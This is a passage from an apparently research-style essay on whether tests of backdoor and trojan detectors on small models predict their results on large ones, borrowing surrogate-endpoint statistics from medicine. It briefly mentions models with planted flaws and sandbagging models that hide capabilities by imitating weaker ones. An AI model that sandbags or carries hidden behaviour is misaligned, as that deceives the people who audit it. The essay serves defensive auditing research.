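The paired flaws must also be a random sample of the whole collection, as Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes. A team that gave its large model the four most realistic flaws, or the four easiest to plant, would break this assumption. The estimate also covers only flaws that a small model can have. For example, some sandbagging models hide their capabilities by imitating a weaker model, but a network that is already weak has few capabilities to hide.

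Pairing small and large models is easier with test questions than with planted flaws. Both models can answer the same questions with little effort, so researchers can collect enough pairs, whereas each pair of planted flaws requires training and auditing two models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to help estimate the performance of a model ten times larger, and finds that even smaller models also work. *CELEUS* (2026) combines Llama 3 8B with models of about 70 billion parameters, from the same family and from others, to certify the large model's error rate.

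AuditBench is already close to a paired design because it has versions of its behaviours in both Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen3 14B. If 13 behaviours were available at both sizes and the scores at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.94. However, the two models come from different families, and almost half of the 13 Qwen organisms in one screening did not show their behaviour reliably. A low correlation might come from either of these problems rather than the difference in size.

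### When small models could replace large ones

Medicine has formal standards for replacing a difficult measurement with an easier one. In cancer trials the outcome that matters is often survival, but measuring it takes many patients and years of follow-up, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that can stand in for it. The statistician Ross Prentice's classic 1989 definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect on that outcome.

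A surrogate can predict the outcome well for individual patients and still fail this standard. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that a common cause, such as a patient's general health, can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment shortens lives even though it improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate results live longer. Prentice's criterion is also hard to verify. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to verify it, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

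Statisticians therefore turned to evidence from many trials. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on the true outcome against its effect on the surrogate, then measure how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome. If it predicts well, the surrogate has trial-level validity.

The same distinction matters when a developer chooses between detectors. Suppose detector A finds three flaws in 90%, 70% and 50% of runs on small models, and detector B finds them in 80%, 60% and 40%. On large models, A's rates fall to 50%, 30% and 10%, and B's fall to 70%, 50% and 30%. Each detector's scores on small models correlate perfectly across flaws with its scores on large models, yet A is better only on the small ones. A high correlation across flaws would help estimate one detector's average score, as in the paired design, but choosing between detectors on small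 models requires evidence that improvements on small models predict improvements on large ones.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level validation to AI products. Schultzberg asks whether a company can release a change, such as a new prompt, because it scores better on an offline test, without trying it on users. He proves that validity within each trial and validity across trials can each hold without the other. He also derives a rule for releasing a change only if the offline gain is large enough to keep the risk of harming users below a set limit.

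The rule settles few cases even when the offline test is good. In Schultzberg's main example, offline effects explain 60% of the variation in effects on users, and the permitted risk is 10%. The rule releases 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a trial with users. It also needs a long record of past changes. In simulations with a 5% limit, the true risk exceeded the limit in 20% of cases when the rule was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. By comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence on whether rankings hold across model sizes came from three detectors.

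Precise measurement can't make up for a weak relationship. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 tests of news headlines, using an AI judge's ratings of clarity to predict clicks. Most of the variation in both measures was real rather than noise, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the rule required a trial for every headline. Clarity may have been the wrong thing to rate, since people don't necessarily click on clear headlines.

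Detectors also have to be compared within a suitable class. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which offline effects predict nothing, but pooling them gives an apparent R² of 0.81 because one group has higher averages on both measures. The same could happen with trojan detectors. If trigger-inversion methods did better than weight analysis at both scales, a plot of all the methods would show a strong relationship, even if small-model scores didn't predict which inversion method was best on large models.

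Validation can also go out of date. Once a developer relies on small models alone, it no longer has the large-model results that would show whether the relationship between small-model and large-model results has changed. Schultzberg's remedy is to keep testing a random share of the cases that would otherwise be settled by the rule.

A weaker relationship may be enough for some purposes. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared language models' responses with those of people in the same experiments. The main effects had the same direction in the models as in people, but they were too small in Gemma and some were too large in Llama. The paper concludes that such models may be useful for screening hypotheses but not for estimating the size of effects in people. If the same holds for backdoor detectors, tests on small models could help researchers choose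 which detectors to try on large ones, but not predict how those detectors would score.

### Uses that don't require substitution

Trials on small models can find bugs before anyone pays for large ones, since many faults in data or software don't depend on model size. The mislabelled networks in TrojAI's first round and the misplaced user messages in AuditBench's training data were both such faults. These trials can also show what drives a method's running time, such as vocabulary size in BAIT's case.

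They can also show where the variation in a detector's scores comes from. With hundreds of cheap models, researchers can separate the effects of the recipe, the planted flaw and the random seed, and use the results to design a study of large models. Suppose that preparing a new recipe costs ten times as much as training and auditing one more model with it. If r is now the correlation between results on models from the same recipe, the best number of models per recipe is

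√(10 × (1 − r) / r)

This gives about five models per recipe if r is 0.3, and one or two if r is 0.8. The correlation may differ in large models, but a wrong guess about it only makes the study less efficient. The researchers can still calculate a valid interval from the large-model results.

Planning the size of a study works the same way. A team that saw a sensitivity of 90% on small networks, and expects the same on large ones, needs about 35 large trojaned models to estimate it to within ten percentage points. If the true sensitivity is 75%, the estimate will be less precise than planned, with a margin of about 14 points, but the small-network results will not have biased it.

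Failure on small models is a good reason to reject a detection method only if small models are easier for that method, and sometimes they are not. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which makes a model describe its own planted behaviour, was about twice as successful on a 14-billion-parameter model as on one with 600 million. The adapter depends on the model's ability to describe itself, which small models may lack. Weight analysis could also do worse on small networks trained from scratch than on a large model fine-tuned from a public one, where it can subtract the public model's weights.

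König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue more generally that an ability that emerges only above a certain model size can't be studied in smaller models. They add that experiments on small models alone can never show whether a result holds at a larger scale, so someone has to check it on larger models. This applies to failures as well as successes.

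A failure on small models therefore justifies rejecting a method only when the cause of the failure would persist in a large model. For example, a scanner that searches only for fixed phrases will miss a trojan that has no fixed phrase, whatever the model's size. If the cause is unclear, researchers can try the method on large model organisms with blatant flaws, which are easy cases at the right scale. Very few are needed, because a method that could find 80% of such flaws would miss two independent ones in a row only 4% of the time.
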